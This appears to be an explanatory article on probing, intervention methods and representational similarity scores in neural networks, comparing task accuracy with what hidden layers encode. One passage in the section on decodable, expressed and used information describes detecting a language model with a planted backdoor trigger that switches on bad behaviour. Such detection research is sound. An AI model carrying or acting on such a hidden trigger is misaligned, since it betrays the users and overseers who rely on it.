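# Measuring the gap between task performance and internal representations in neural networks

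## What task accuracy and internal representations can each show

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. People usually judge a network only by its final list, for example by whether an image classifier names the right animal or a language model gives the right capital. A network's task accuracy is the share of test items for which its own output is correct. Researchers can also inspect the lists in between, which do not always match what the output suggests. Two networks with the same accuracy can organise a task quite differently inside, and a network's middle layers can contain an answer that never reaches the output. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have tried to quantify such mismatches by comparing task accuracy with some measure of what the inner layers contain. These numbers are easy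 to compute, but it is also easy to read too much into them.

### Hidden states, probes and AUC

A hidden state is the vector of activations at one layer for a given input. Language models of the dominant design, the transformer, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a separate vector for each token at each layer, so there a hidden state belongs to one layer and one token position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write the step from one layer to the next as

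h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Attention (Attn) adds information from other positions, producing the state h′. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, then transforms each position separately. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the model produces "Paris" from the numbers in the top-layer hidden state at "is".

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input, or the correct answer, from a network's hidden states. To train and test one, a researcher runs the network on a few thousand labelled inputs, stores the hidden states from one layer, fits the classifier to some of them and scores it on the rest. The network's weights don't change. The usual choice is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "yes" if the total passes a cut-off. If such a probe correctly classifies 95 per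 cent of new sentences as past or present tense, tense is decodable from that layer.

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier. Probe error fell almost without interruption, from 99 per cent on the raw pixels to 31 per cent after the last of sixteen blocks. The error falls because the information takes a form that a linear classifier can use more easily. By the data processing inequality, a later layer holds at most as much information about the picture as an earlier one. "Decodable" therefore always means "decodable by this kind of probe, with this much training data". A powerful enough probe will find nearly anything, provided the state has preserved the input. John Hewitt's essay *Designing and Interpreting Probes* gives the example of a network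 trained to classify a camera's pictures, from which nobody concludes that the camera learned to classify.

Unlike accuracy, AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on where the cut-off lies. *LxCIM* (2025), a paper on classifier metrics, describes it as the chance that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a probe assigns three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.3. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true–false pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. The probe's accuracy is 60 per cent with a cut-off at 0.5 and 80 per cent with a cut-off at 0.35, but the AUC is 0.83 in both cases. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026)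 contains a short proof that any strictly increasing change to the scores leaves it the same. However, AUC does not show which cut-off to use, as *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) points out, and a system that has to answer must use one. Comparing a probe's AUC with a model's accuracy therefore mixes two different quantities.

### Decodable, expressed, used

Information is decodable if a probe can recover it from a network's hidden states, expressed if it shows in the network's output, and used if changing it inside the network changes the output in the predicted way. Consider a model that reads "The keys to the cabinet" and must continue with "is" or "are". If a probe recovers "plural" from the hidden state, grammatical number is decodable there, and if the model writes "are", it has expressed that number. Neither result shows whether the model chose "are" using the information that the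 probe found.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes the difficulty to training the probe separately from the network, which leaves the probe's score unconnected to the network's original task. In some experiments, erasing decodable information barely harmed the network's output. Decodability can still be enough for detection. Barez and colleagues describe a linear detector for a model with a planted backdoor, a trigger that switches on bad behaviour. Its makers built it from the difference between hidden states after "yes" and after "no" to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and it identified triggered inputs with an AUC above 0.99. Explaining why the model behaves as it does, however, requires intervening on the model.

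Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of the network into another. For example, researchers can save the state at "France" while the model processes "The capital of France is" and insert it at "Italy" in "The capital of Italy is". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, later layers used the country information in that state. Researchers usually measure the effect as M(original run) − M(patched run), where M might be the output margin, which here is the model's score for "Rome" minus its score for "Paris".

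Ablation replaces a component's activations with zeros or with their average over many inputs, or removes only the direction that a probe has found. If w is the probe's weight vector, removing its direction changes the hidden state h to h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w. If the model is then as likely to write "is" as "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", the ablation has removed something that affected its choice of verb.

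Steering changes a model's hidden state from h to h + αv, where v is a vector and α sets the strength. A common choice for v is the average hidden state on requests the model refuses minus the average on requests it carries out. Adding this vector makes the model more likely to refuse.

All of these tests can give misleading results. Ablation may leave the output unchanged because the network keeps the same information elsewhere, so Barez and colleagues warn that an unchanged output does not prove the information was unused. Ablation may also damage neighbouring information. A steering vector can produce the desired behaviour through a mechanism the network does not ordinarily use.

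### How accuracy and representation can part

| | The internal representation is orderly, or the answer is decodable | The internal representation is disorderly, or the answer is not decodable |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is correct** | Agreement: the network gives the right answer and its hidden states reflect the structure of the task | Gap: correct answers from a poorly organised encoding |
| **The output is wrong** | Gap: an encoded answer that the output does not give | Agreement: the network fails, and a probe finds nothing either |

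A network can give correct answers even when its internal encoding is poorly organised. For example, a network that has memorised every product up to 12 × 12 and one that has learned to multiply will score alike on a test of the times tables. Probing for the answer does little to distinguish them. The final layer of an ordinary classifier is itself a linear readout, so whenever the output is correct, the answer can be decoded from that layer's input. Researchers instead look at the quantities that determine the answer, or at how the hidden states are arranged relative to one another.

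An encoded answer that the output does not give is a different matter, and here probes for the answer are the natural tool. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, observe that a language model which fails a test of syntax may never have encoded the relevant structure, or may have encoded it and failed to use it at the output. The test score is the same in both cases. (Other researchers have given a formal definition to one version of this gap, under the name of hidden knowledge.)

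Linguists have drawn a similar distinction since Noam Chomsky's work of the 1960s. They separate competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in speech, which tiredness, distraction and limited memory can disrupt. A slip of the tongue does not show that the speaker has lost the grammar. Lu and colleagues cite recent work that applies these terms to language models whose hidden states hold more information than their outputs express. The analogy is natural but loose. Speakers are supposed to draw on their competence when they speak, whereas a probe can find information that plays no part in producing a network's output. The analogy also fits only networks that encode more than they express, and not those that give correct answers from a disordered encoding.

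### Controls for probes

A probe's accuracy can't be interpreted without knowing what the probe would have scored anyway. Belinkov asks, for example, whether 87.8 per cent is high or low. If 85 per cent of the test items have the same label, a classifier that always gives that label does nearly as well.

The next simplest control is to shuffle the labels randomly among the items and retrain the probe. The retrained probe should do no better than guessing on new items. If it does, the likely cause is a leak between training and test data. Passing this control shows little about what the original probe detected. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) trained probes on eight language models to recover relations such as "parallel" or "tangent" between shapes in technical drawings written out as text. The probes scored 0.678 to 0.720 in macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1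 that gives each relation equal weight. These scores were 0.558 to 0.597 higher than those of probes trained on shuffled labels. The shuffled-label probes therefore scored about 0.12, as expected from guessing among eight relations, so the comparison corrected only for chance and did not rule out other explanations for the original probes' scores.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a stiffer test. A probe for parts of speech might simply learn, word by word, that "walk" is a verb (the example comes from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025)) and never draw on any grammatical category in the hidden states. A control task accordingly gives every word in the vocabulary one random label and keeps it wherever the word occurs, so that "walk" might count as an adverb throughout. No network can have learned these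 labels beforehand. A probe can still succeed on new sentences, by recognising the word and recalling its label, and this is exactly the ability that per-item shuffling fails to measure. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on a control task with arbitrary labels. The difference between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the second learned arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo.

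Several researchers have criticised selectivity. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues object that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in a control task. They argue that this makes the task unlike natural language and trivial for a probe that only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, making it the least selective of the methods compared, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper also questions the assumption that the representation cannot help a probe predict random labels. Belinkov adds that the design suits properties of single words, and that it is unclear how to extend it to whole sentences.

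A control has to match the shortcut available to the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to separate hidden states that succeed when patched from those that fail. States from early in a chain of written reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis still beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

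Another baseline is an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. If a probe does as well on it as on the trained network, the property was decodable without training. This baseline can be high. Alain and Bengio found that the random layers of a network for handwritten digits cut probe error from 8 to 2 per cent before any training. For the drawings, Liang and colleagues obtained 0.475 to 0.546 from untrained copies, a far more demanding comparison than the 0.12 from shuffled labels. But training may still have contributed something when the scores are nearly equal. Hewitt and Liang got 96.6 per cent from ELMo's second layer and 96.3 from an untrained layer on top of ELMo's word vectors, but selectivity was 31.4 for the second layer and 20.6 for the untrained one. Apparently the probe on the untrained layer had easier access to the identity of each word and could use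 it to reach much the same accuracy.

Finally, training a classifier directly on the input shows whether the property can be recovered without the network. On the drawings, a linear classifier given the raw numbers reached 0.372, but gradient-boosted trees, which are more flexible, reached 0.697, level with the probes. The language models had therefore put relations already present in the input into a form that a linear probe could read.

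### A worked example

A hypothetical language model answers 1,000 yes/no questions, half of which have the answer "yes", and gets 55 per cent right. A linear probe trained on its hidden states gets 90 per cent right. The same kind of probe, trained on the hidden states of an untrained copy of the model, gets 85 per cent right.

The 35-point difference between probe and model shows that a linear classifier can answer most of the questions from the hidden states, and that the model's own answers do not reflect this information. It does not show that the model knows the answers and fails to give them, because an untrained copy, which has learned nothing, would have the same gap. The probe scores 85% on the copy's hidden states, and the copy's own answers would be right about half the time, so the difference is again 85 − 50 = 35 points. A linear classifier, a set of labels and an input that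 makes the questions fairly easy to sort are enough to produce a gap of this size.

Training added 5 points to decodability, raising it from 85 to 90. A difference of that size is unlikely to be sampling noise on 1,000 questions but easily could be on 100, and another random initialisation might shift the baseline. The gain is also a little larger than it seems, because it removes a third of the baseline's errors. The ELMo figures show that two probes can reach similar scores in different ways, and a control task suited to these questions would help to tell whether that has happened here.

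The 55 per cent figure is suspect too. The probe was trained on labelled examples, and the model may not have been given any. The model may also be biased towards "yes". If it outputs "yes" for all 500 questions where that is right and for 450 of the other 500, its accuracy is 55 per cent. But its output margin for "yes" over "no" could still be higher on every true "yes" than on every true "no", which would give an AUC of 1. In that case the information has reached the output, and the errors come from a cut-off in the wrong place.

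None of the three percentages measures whether the model uses what the probe finds. Testing that would require changing the hidden state along the probe's direction and checking whether the model's answers change. Checking only the probe's own predictions would not be enough, because they would almost certainly change anyway.

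## Linear networks that compute the same function with different representations

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives every internal representation that a two-layer linear network can have for a given performance. It proves that two such networks can compute the same function with different representations, or different functions with similar representations.

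The network multiplies an input x by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden state h, then multiplies h by a matrix W₂ to get the output y:

h = W₁x, y = W₂h = W₂W₁x

The network applies no nonlinearity between W₁ and W₂, so the single matrix W₂W₁ could compute the same function. The hidden layer adds an internal representation but no extra computing power. Many pairs of matrices have the same product, and each pair can produce different hidden states.

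### One function, many hidden layers

Take any invertible matrix G, meaning one whose effect another matrix, G⁻¹, undoes. Replace W₁ by GW₁ and W₂ by W₂G⁻¹. The output is now

(W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁)x = W₂(G⁻¹G)W₁x = W₂W₁x

which is the old output for every possible x, whether or not it appears in a test. The hidden state, however, has changed from h to Gh. Researchers often describe a representation by the similarities between hidden states, for instance their inner products. For two inputs a and b, the inner product becomes

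(Gh_a)ᵀ(Gh_b) = h_aᵀ(GᵀG)h_b

This equals h_aᵀh_b for all hidden states only if GᵀG is the identity matrix, which means G is a rotation or a reflection. If G also scales every hidden state by the same factor, the dot products change but the angles between hidden states do not. Any other G changes some of the angles too.

For a numerical example, let W₁ and W₂ both be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so the network outputs its input unchanged, and let a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). We then apply the shear G = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], whose inverse is [[1, −1], [0, 1]].

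| | Identity network | Sheared network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state for a | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Hidden state for b | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Cosine between them | 0 | 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 |
| Output for a | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Output for b | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The shear makes the two hidden states overlap, and the new second layer removes the overlap by subtracting the second hidden number from the first. The hidden states for a and b are therefore unrelated in the original network and fairly similar in the sheared one, even though both networks produce identical outputs.

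Two networks can also have the same hidden states but compute different functions. If W₁ is still the identity but W₂ = [[0, 1], [1, 0]], which swaps the two numbers, the hidden states are exactly those of the identity network, but the output for a is now (0, 1) and the output for b is (1, 0). If the outputs stand for two classes and the identity network gets both items right, the swapped network gets both wrong, but a score that compares only hidden states will not distinguish them. A linear probe on the swapped network's hidden states could still classify both items correctly, so this is a minimal example of a network that encodes the right answer but does not output it.

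Linear probes are less sensitive to G than similarities are. If a probe with weight vector w computes some number from h, a probe with weights (G⁻¹)ᵀw computes the same number from Gh. Retraining the probe therefore recovers its score, at least when there is enough data and no penalty on large probe weights. But probe results can still differ between networks that compute the same function, because their hidden states need not be related by an invertible G. Suppose the task is to report the first of two input numbers, with W₂ = [1, 0]. W₁ can be the identity, or it can keep the first number and set the second to zero. Both networks always give the right answer without using the second number, but that number can be decoded only from the hidden state of the network whose W₁ is the identity.

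### Task-specific and task-agnostic solutions

Braun and colleagues measure performance by mean squared error and assume that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input or the output, whichever is smaller. They make no assumption about the structure of the data or about the learning algorithm. The best possible weights are then all those that satisfy

W₂W₁Σ_xx = Σ_yx

where Σ_xx is the covariance matrix of the inputs and Σ_yx the covariance matrix of targets with inputs. Within this set they distinguish four overlapping classes, according to what else the weights minimise. In the table, X is the matrix whose columns are the training inputs, and ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A.

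| Class of solution | Minimises, besides the training error | Similarities between hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Vary with the choice of weights |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖², the size of the whole function | Vary with the choice of weights |
| Minimum representation-norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², the size of the hidden states and readout weights | Follow from the training data |
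| Minimum weight-norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², the size of all the weights | Follow from the training data |

The paper calls a representation task-specific if the training data determine all the similarities between its hidden states, and task-agnostic if the similarities also depend on which of the equally good weights the network has. The general linear and least-squares classes allow almost any arrangement of the hidden states. In the two minimum-norm classes, the hidden states can differ only by a rotation or reflection.

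In minimum representation-norm solutions, items with similar outputs get similar hidden states. If K is the matrix of inner products between hidden states and Ŷ is the matrix of the network's outputs on the training items, the paper's formula for K implies K² = ŶᵀŶ. In minimum weight-norm solutions, hidden-state similarities also reflect the similarities between the inputs. The two classes of solution coincide when the input features are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

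The paper illustrates the difference with a network that must place 16 items, such as a pea, in a hierarchy of categories (alive, plant, vegetable and so on). The input for each item is a random vector. Braun and colleagues found weights that solve the task and produce hidden activations that together form the shape of an elephant. In a minimum representation-norm solution to the same task, the activations look like noise, but items closer together in the hierarchy have more similar activations. Whether activations look orderly is therefore a poor guide to whether they reflect the task.

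### Why noise in the parameters narrows the choice

If nearly any representation will do, it is puzzling that trained networks and brains so often have representations that mirror the task. Braun and colleagues consider three possible advantages of such representations. Two of them, better performance on new data and robustness to input noise, do not explain the pattern, because both depend on the weights only through the product W₂W₁, which G does not change. Random noise of variance σ² in each input value adds (σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖² to the expected error, so it favours least-squares solutions, whose representations can still be task-agnostic.

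Noise in the weights themselves is different. A random error in W₂ acts on the hidden state, so it does more damage when hidden states are large. A random error in W₁ passes through W₂ on its way to the output, so large readout weights amplify it. With the noise in each layer suitably scaled, the expected error over P training items is

(1/2P)(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + c)

where c does not depend on which of the optimal weights the network has. The first two terms are exactly what minimum representation-norm solutions minimise, and no other solutions do as well.

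In the two-input example, these terms add up to 2 + 2 = 4 for the identity network and 3 + 3 = 6 for the sheared one. Doubling W₁ and halving W₂ would give 8 + 0.5 = 8.5. In general, if G stretches the plane by factors s₁ and s₂ along two perpendicular directions, the sum is

s₁² + 1/s₁² + s₂² + 1/s₂²

The value of s² + 1/s² is at least 2, and equals 2 only when s = 1, so the sum reaches its minimum of 4 only if G doesn't stretch or shrink any direction. Such a G is a rotation or a reflection, which leaves all the similarities unchanged. Parameter noise also favors hidden states without information the output doesn't need. In the network that outputs the first of two numbers, the sum for the same two inputs is 3 if the hidden state keeps the second number and 2 if it doesn't.

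The result shows which weights would be best under parameter noise, but not that noise shapes the representations of real networks. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of training on small random batches, could also shape them. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, explain a theorem about SGD from *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025). They approximate SGD as minimising the training error plus a small multiple of the average squared gradient. By the same argument with an invertible matrix, two deep linear networks have representations that don't match for almost all weights with minimal error. For the weights that also have the smallest gradients, the networks' hidden layers match up to rotation and overall scale, even if the networks differ in depth and received differently transformed versions of the same inputs.

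The two explanations are closer than they look. For a two-layer network whose targets contain independent noise of equal strength in every output, the average squared gradient is proportional to

N · (average of ‖h‖²) + ‖W₂‖² · (average of ‖x‖²)

where N is the number of outputs. Parameter noise of equal variance in both layers adds the same combination to the error, apart from constants. A task-specific representation in such a network could therefore come from robustness to noise or simply from the training method, and inspecting the representation would not settle which.

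The match that SGD produces is also fragile. Ziyin and Chuang show that if training takes infinitely small steps, without the gradient penalty, the representation still depends on the initial weights. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, breaks the match between networks whose inputs differ by a transformation. This is compatible with what Braun and colleagues prove about minimum weight-norm solutions, because the training data determine the similarities in those solutions, partly through the inputs. Ziyin and Chuang also cite a similarity of about 0.2 between real models, where their theorem predicts 1.

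### Consequences for gap measures

Task accuracy alone cannot determine the representation, even on a harder test, because the identity network and the sheared network give the same output for every input. If a gap measure shows a disorderly representation behind correct answers, it may well be accurate. In the linear case, however, the disorder implies only that small errors in the weights would do more harm, not that the network will fail on new items.

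Agreement between representations needs equally careful interpretation. Braun and colleagues let the weights of small networks drift randomly among equally good solutions, then used linear regression to predict one network's hidden states from another's. The predictions were slightly better on average when the two networks computed the same function, but they depended far more on the class of solution. Comparisons based on similarities between hidden states were stable only when both networks had task-specific representations. Even then, a minimum representation-norm network did not perfectly match a minimum weight-norm network that computed the same function.

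In the same simulations, a linear decoder fitted to the hidden states at the start of the walk soon gave large errors, although the network's function had not changed. A rotation of the hidden states is enough to cause this. If a probe trained on an earlier version of a model fails on a later one, the information may still be there in a different direction, so researchers need to retrain the probe before concluding that the information is gone.

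### How far the result carries over to nonlinear networks

Most networks apply a nonlinear function between layers, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) proves that the next layer can exactly undo an invertible matrix G applied before ReLU only if G reorders the neurons and multiplies each by a positive number. Godfrey and colleagues tested this on a small image classifier by transforming one layer, freezing the network up to that point and retraining the rest. Accuracy fell much less after a random transformation of the permitted kind than after a random rotation, which a linear network could have undone with no loss of accuracy.

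The permitted changes can still alter the similarity between hidden states. For example, the hidden states (1, 1) and (1, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Multiplying the first neuron's activity by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 raises the similarity to 0.995 without changing the network's output.

Networks can differ more if they need to agree only on a finite set of inputs. With a ReLU added to their hidden layers, the identity and sheared networks both still give the correct outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1), because none of the hidden values is negative. A test on those two inputs would not show that the networks now compute different functions. For (1, −1), the identity network gives (1, 0) and the sheared network gives (0, 0).

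Braun and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted it until its hidden activations for 1,024 training images resembled a picture of two elephants. The adjustment had to preserve only the predicted classes, not the full outputs, and it did so for every image in the training set. This shows that networks with the same accuracy on those images can have different representations.

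The evidence from nonlinear networks is weaker for noise. Braun and colleagues took networks trained from eight random initialisations and altered them by rescaling neurons, duplicating them, or adding neurons with no outgoing weights, all of which preserve the output exactly. All three changes made test error rise faster under parameter noise, with duplication the least harmful. But duplicating every neuron doubles all the inner products between hidden states and leaves their cosines unchanged, so a network can lose robustness without a change in the arrangement of its hidden states. The experiment also compared trained networks with versions altered by hand. In a plain-language summary, the researchers call for studies of whether the link with robustness holds in brains and in networks that people use.

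Parts of a transformer do keep the full linear freedom. An attention head compares tokens by multiplying "query" and "key" vectors, and Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, note that a change to the key weights can cancel any invertible change to the query weights. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes the same freedom between a head's value and output weights. These changes affect vectors inside the head but not what the head adds to the hidden state that passes to the next layer, so a probe on that hidden state would give the same results.

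The outputs of a classifier or language model constrain the representation at its last hidden layer more tightly. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) review a theorem about models whose vectors span the whole representation space. If two such models give every possible answer the same probability on every input, their final hidden states differ only by an invertible linear map, much as in the linear network. This condition is far stricter than equal accuracy. Nearly equal probabilities are not enough, because Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models whose output probabilities become arbitrarily close while their final hidden states stay far from any linear relation.

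Nielsen and colleagues also trained an image classifier twice, with only two numbers in its final hidden state. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but one model placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. The models' output probabilities were not especially close, so the pair does not illustrate the theorem, but it does show that equal performance is weak evidence of similar representations. In separate experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations. Extending the theory to earlier layers would first require a theorem about what the outputs determine in those layers, which they describe as an open problem.

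## Whether representational similarity scores track behaviour

Networks that compute the same function can have different representations, so a score that compares hidden states may not agree with a comparison of outputs. Researchers still often take a high score to mean that two networks, or a network and a brain, do a task in the same way. Several studies have tested how well these scores match behaviour.

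### Computing the three scores

Each score compares two tables of hidden states, A and B, for the same n inputs. Each table has one row per input and one column per neuron, and the two tables can have different numbers of columns.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. To compare two networks, the researcher first computes the dissimilarity between every pair of hidden states within each network, for instance as their distance or one minus their correlation. With n hidden states per network, this gives each network a list of n(n − 1)/2 numbers. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists, so it equals 1 if both networks rank the pairs in the same order.

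Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) as a way to compare networks. The researcher subtracts each column's mean, then takes the inner product of every pair of hidden states, which gives the n × n matrices AAᵀ and BBᵀ. CKA is the cosine between these two matrices, with each treated as one long list of numbers. An equivalent formula avoids the n × n matrices:

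CKA(A, B) = ‖BᵀA‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ · ‖BᵀB‖)

As before, ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. The score runs from 0 to 1.

Procrustes distance measures how closely one set of hidden states can be laid over the other. After centring both tables and scaling them to ‖A‖ = ‖B‖ = 1, the researcher finds the rotation or reflection R that brings B closest to A. The squared distance that remains is

min ‖A − BR‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2‖AᵀB‖\*

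where ‖M‖\* is the sum of the singular values of M, the factors by which M stretches space along perpendicular directions. The result lies between 0, a perfect match, and 2.

The small linear networks from the previous section show how the scores behave on the four inputs (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The identity network's hidden states equal the inputs, and the sheared network's are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, −1). CKA between the two sets of hidden states is 12 / (√8 · √28) ≈ 0.80. For RSA, the table uses Euclidean distances and Spearman's rank correlation.

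| Network compared with the identity network | RSA | CKA | Squared Procrustes distance | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated hidden states, readout adjusted to match | 1 | 1 | 0 | Same |
| Sheared hidden states, readout adjusted to match | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.17 | Same |
| Same hidden states, readout swaps the two numbers | 1 | 1 | 0 | Different |

Rotating or reflecting the hidden states does not change RSA, CKA or Procrustes distance, and neither does shifting every hidden state by the same vector. The exception is RSA based on correlations across neurons, which some rotations and shifts do change. Uniform rescaling does not change RSA or CKA, and it does not change Procrustes distance if the researcher scales the tables first. Other invertible linear maps, such as the shear, can change all three scores.

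Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method, ignores invertible linear maps. It finds pairs of directions, one in each network, along which the activations correlate most strongly, so the sheared network would get a perfect score. Kornblith and colleagues argue that this discards too much information, because networks trained from different random starts develop similar large principal components, the directions along which hidden states vary most. They also prove that any score that ignores all invertible linear maps is the same for every representation with at least as many neurons as input examples, provided no example's hidden state is a weighted sum of the others.

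### Sensitivity and specificity

Nobody knows the true similarity of two trained networks, so, as *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) points out, researchers can only check a similarity score against controls within the comparison. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed using what the representations can do as the ground truth. A score should respond to changes that affect function (sensitivity) and not to changes that leave it intact (specificity).

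The specificity test compared copies of the 12-layer language model BERT that differed only in their random seed. A weighted version of CCA put the seventh layers of two copies further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same copy. CKA did much better than weighted CCA on this test, and Procrustes distance did somewhat better.

To test sensitivity, researchers deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, until the similarity score showed a larger difference between the original and reduced representations than between those of two models trained from different random seeds. They also measured how accurately a linear probe classified the sentiment of film reviews, a task on which guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy.

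| Score | Components deleted before the score registered the change | Probe accuracy, initially 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA does poorly because its formula squares the singular values, which gives the largest ones most of the weight. Suppose hidden states vary along one direction with singular value 10 and along 25 others with singular value 1. Deleting the 25 weak directions removes a fifth of the variance, but CKA between the original and reduced versions is still 0.999, while the squared Procrustes distance between them is 0.21.

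Ding and colleagues then turned the idea into a benchmark. They took the most accurate representation in a set, measured its distance from each of the others, and correlated these distances with the differences in accuracy. When language models varied in layer, seed or deleted components, the rank correlations were between 0.75 and 0.91 for all three scores. However, accuracy in those tests was a probe's accuracy, so the scores tracked what could be decoded from the representations rather than the models' own outputs.

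Other tests compared similarity scores with the models' answers. A hundred copies of BERT, fine-tuned with different seeds, did about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent on pairs where shared words suggest the wrong answer. Similarity scores computed from the ordinary pairs correlated with these differences in accuracy at 0.46 to 0.57. On two further stress tests, with models that also differed in their pretraining seed, no correlation exceeded 0.25. The change of test may not be the only reason for the drop, since accuracy also varied less on those two tests.

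Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to 24 scores in *ReSi* and found none that was reliably best. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. The results also depend on how finely a test measures behaviour. For BERT models trained to classify sentiment, CKA's correlation with differences in accuracy was −0.06, but its correlation with differences in output probabilities was 0.48. Accuracy is the coarser measure because two models can be equally accurate while misclassifying different sentences.

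### Agreement with behaviour in vision models

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared 19 vision models on 20 image sets. Seventeen sets showed everyday objects, many of them altered, for example by turning them into sketches or silhouettes, adding noise, or giving one kind of object the texture of another. On the other three, the models classified textures, flowers or faces.

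For each model and image set, the study used a linear classifier trained on the model's hidden states, mostly from the layer just before the output. Some measures compared the classifiers' full class probabilities on new images, others compared which classes the models confused, and others compared whether two models were right and wrong on the same images. Cohen's kappa, one of this last group, measures agreement beyond what the two accuracies would produce by chance. The study then correlated the models' behavioural similarities with their similarities on each representational score.

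| Score | Mean correlation with behavioural similarity |
|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.70 |
| CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Linear predictivity, a common score in neuroscience, measures how accurately a linear regression predicts one system's activations from the other's. Its weak result is probably due to its flexibility. Bo and colleagues note that trained networks can predict the activations of untrained ones well. The behavioural measures agreed with each other much more closely (mean correlation 0.85) than the representational scores did (0.58).

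The ranking supports scores that preserve the overall geometry of the hidden states, but the comparison was coarse. The 19 models included untrained versions of four architectures, and the three top-ranked scores were also the best at separating trained from untrained models. Much of their agreement with behaviour may come from that contrast, which is weak evidence of how well they would rank several competent models. The comparison also took its "behaviour" from a classifier fitted to the hidden states. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that reading out decisions differently, such as from only a few neurons, could change the results.

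### Comparing decisions image by image

RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance count every difference in the hidden states, whether or not it matters for the task. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, compare only the part that bears on a decision. For a pair of categories, such as cars and boats, the method works as follows:

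1. Reduce each system's responses to 25 principal components.
2. Find the direction that best separates the two categories.
3. Project every image onto that direction. The resulting number, the decision variable, states how strongly the system's response favours one category over the other.
4. Correlate the two systems' decision variables across the images of each category, and average over categories and pairs.

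Step 4 compares images within a category, so a high score requires two systems to represent the same cars as boat-like, not just to distinguish cars from boats. To correct for noise, Qian and colleagues split each system's neurons in half and divide the correlation between systems by the correlation between halves of the same system.

The method was applied to recordings from two macaques that viewed 3,200 images in eight categories, with 100 neurons per animal from the visual areas V4 and IT. The two monkeys' decision variables correlated at 0.57. For 43 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the average correlation with the monkeys was 0.29, and it fell as the networks' ImageNet accuracy rose (r = −0.70). Training on larger datasets did not raise the correlation, which averaged 0.24 for 13 such models. Networks trained to resist adversarial images, which contain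 small changes designed to cause errors, averaged 0.27 with the monkeys but 0.69 with one another.

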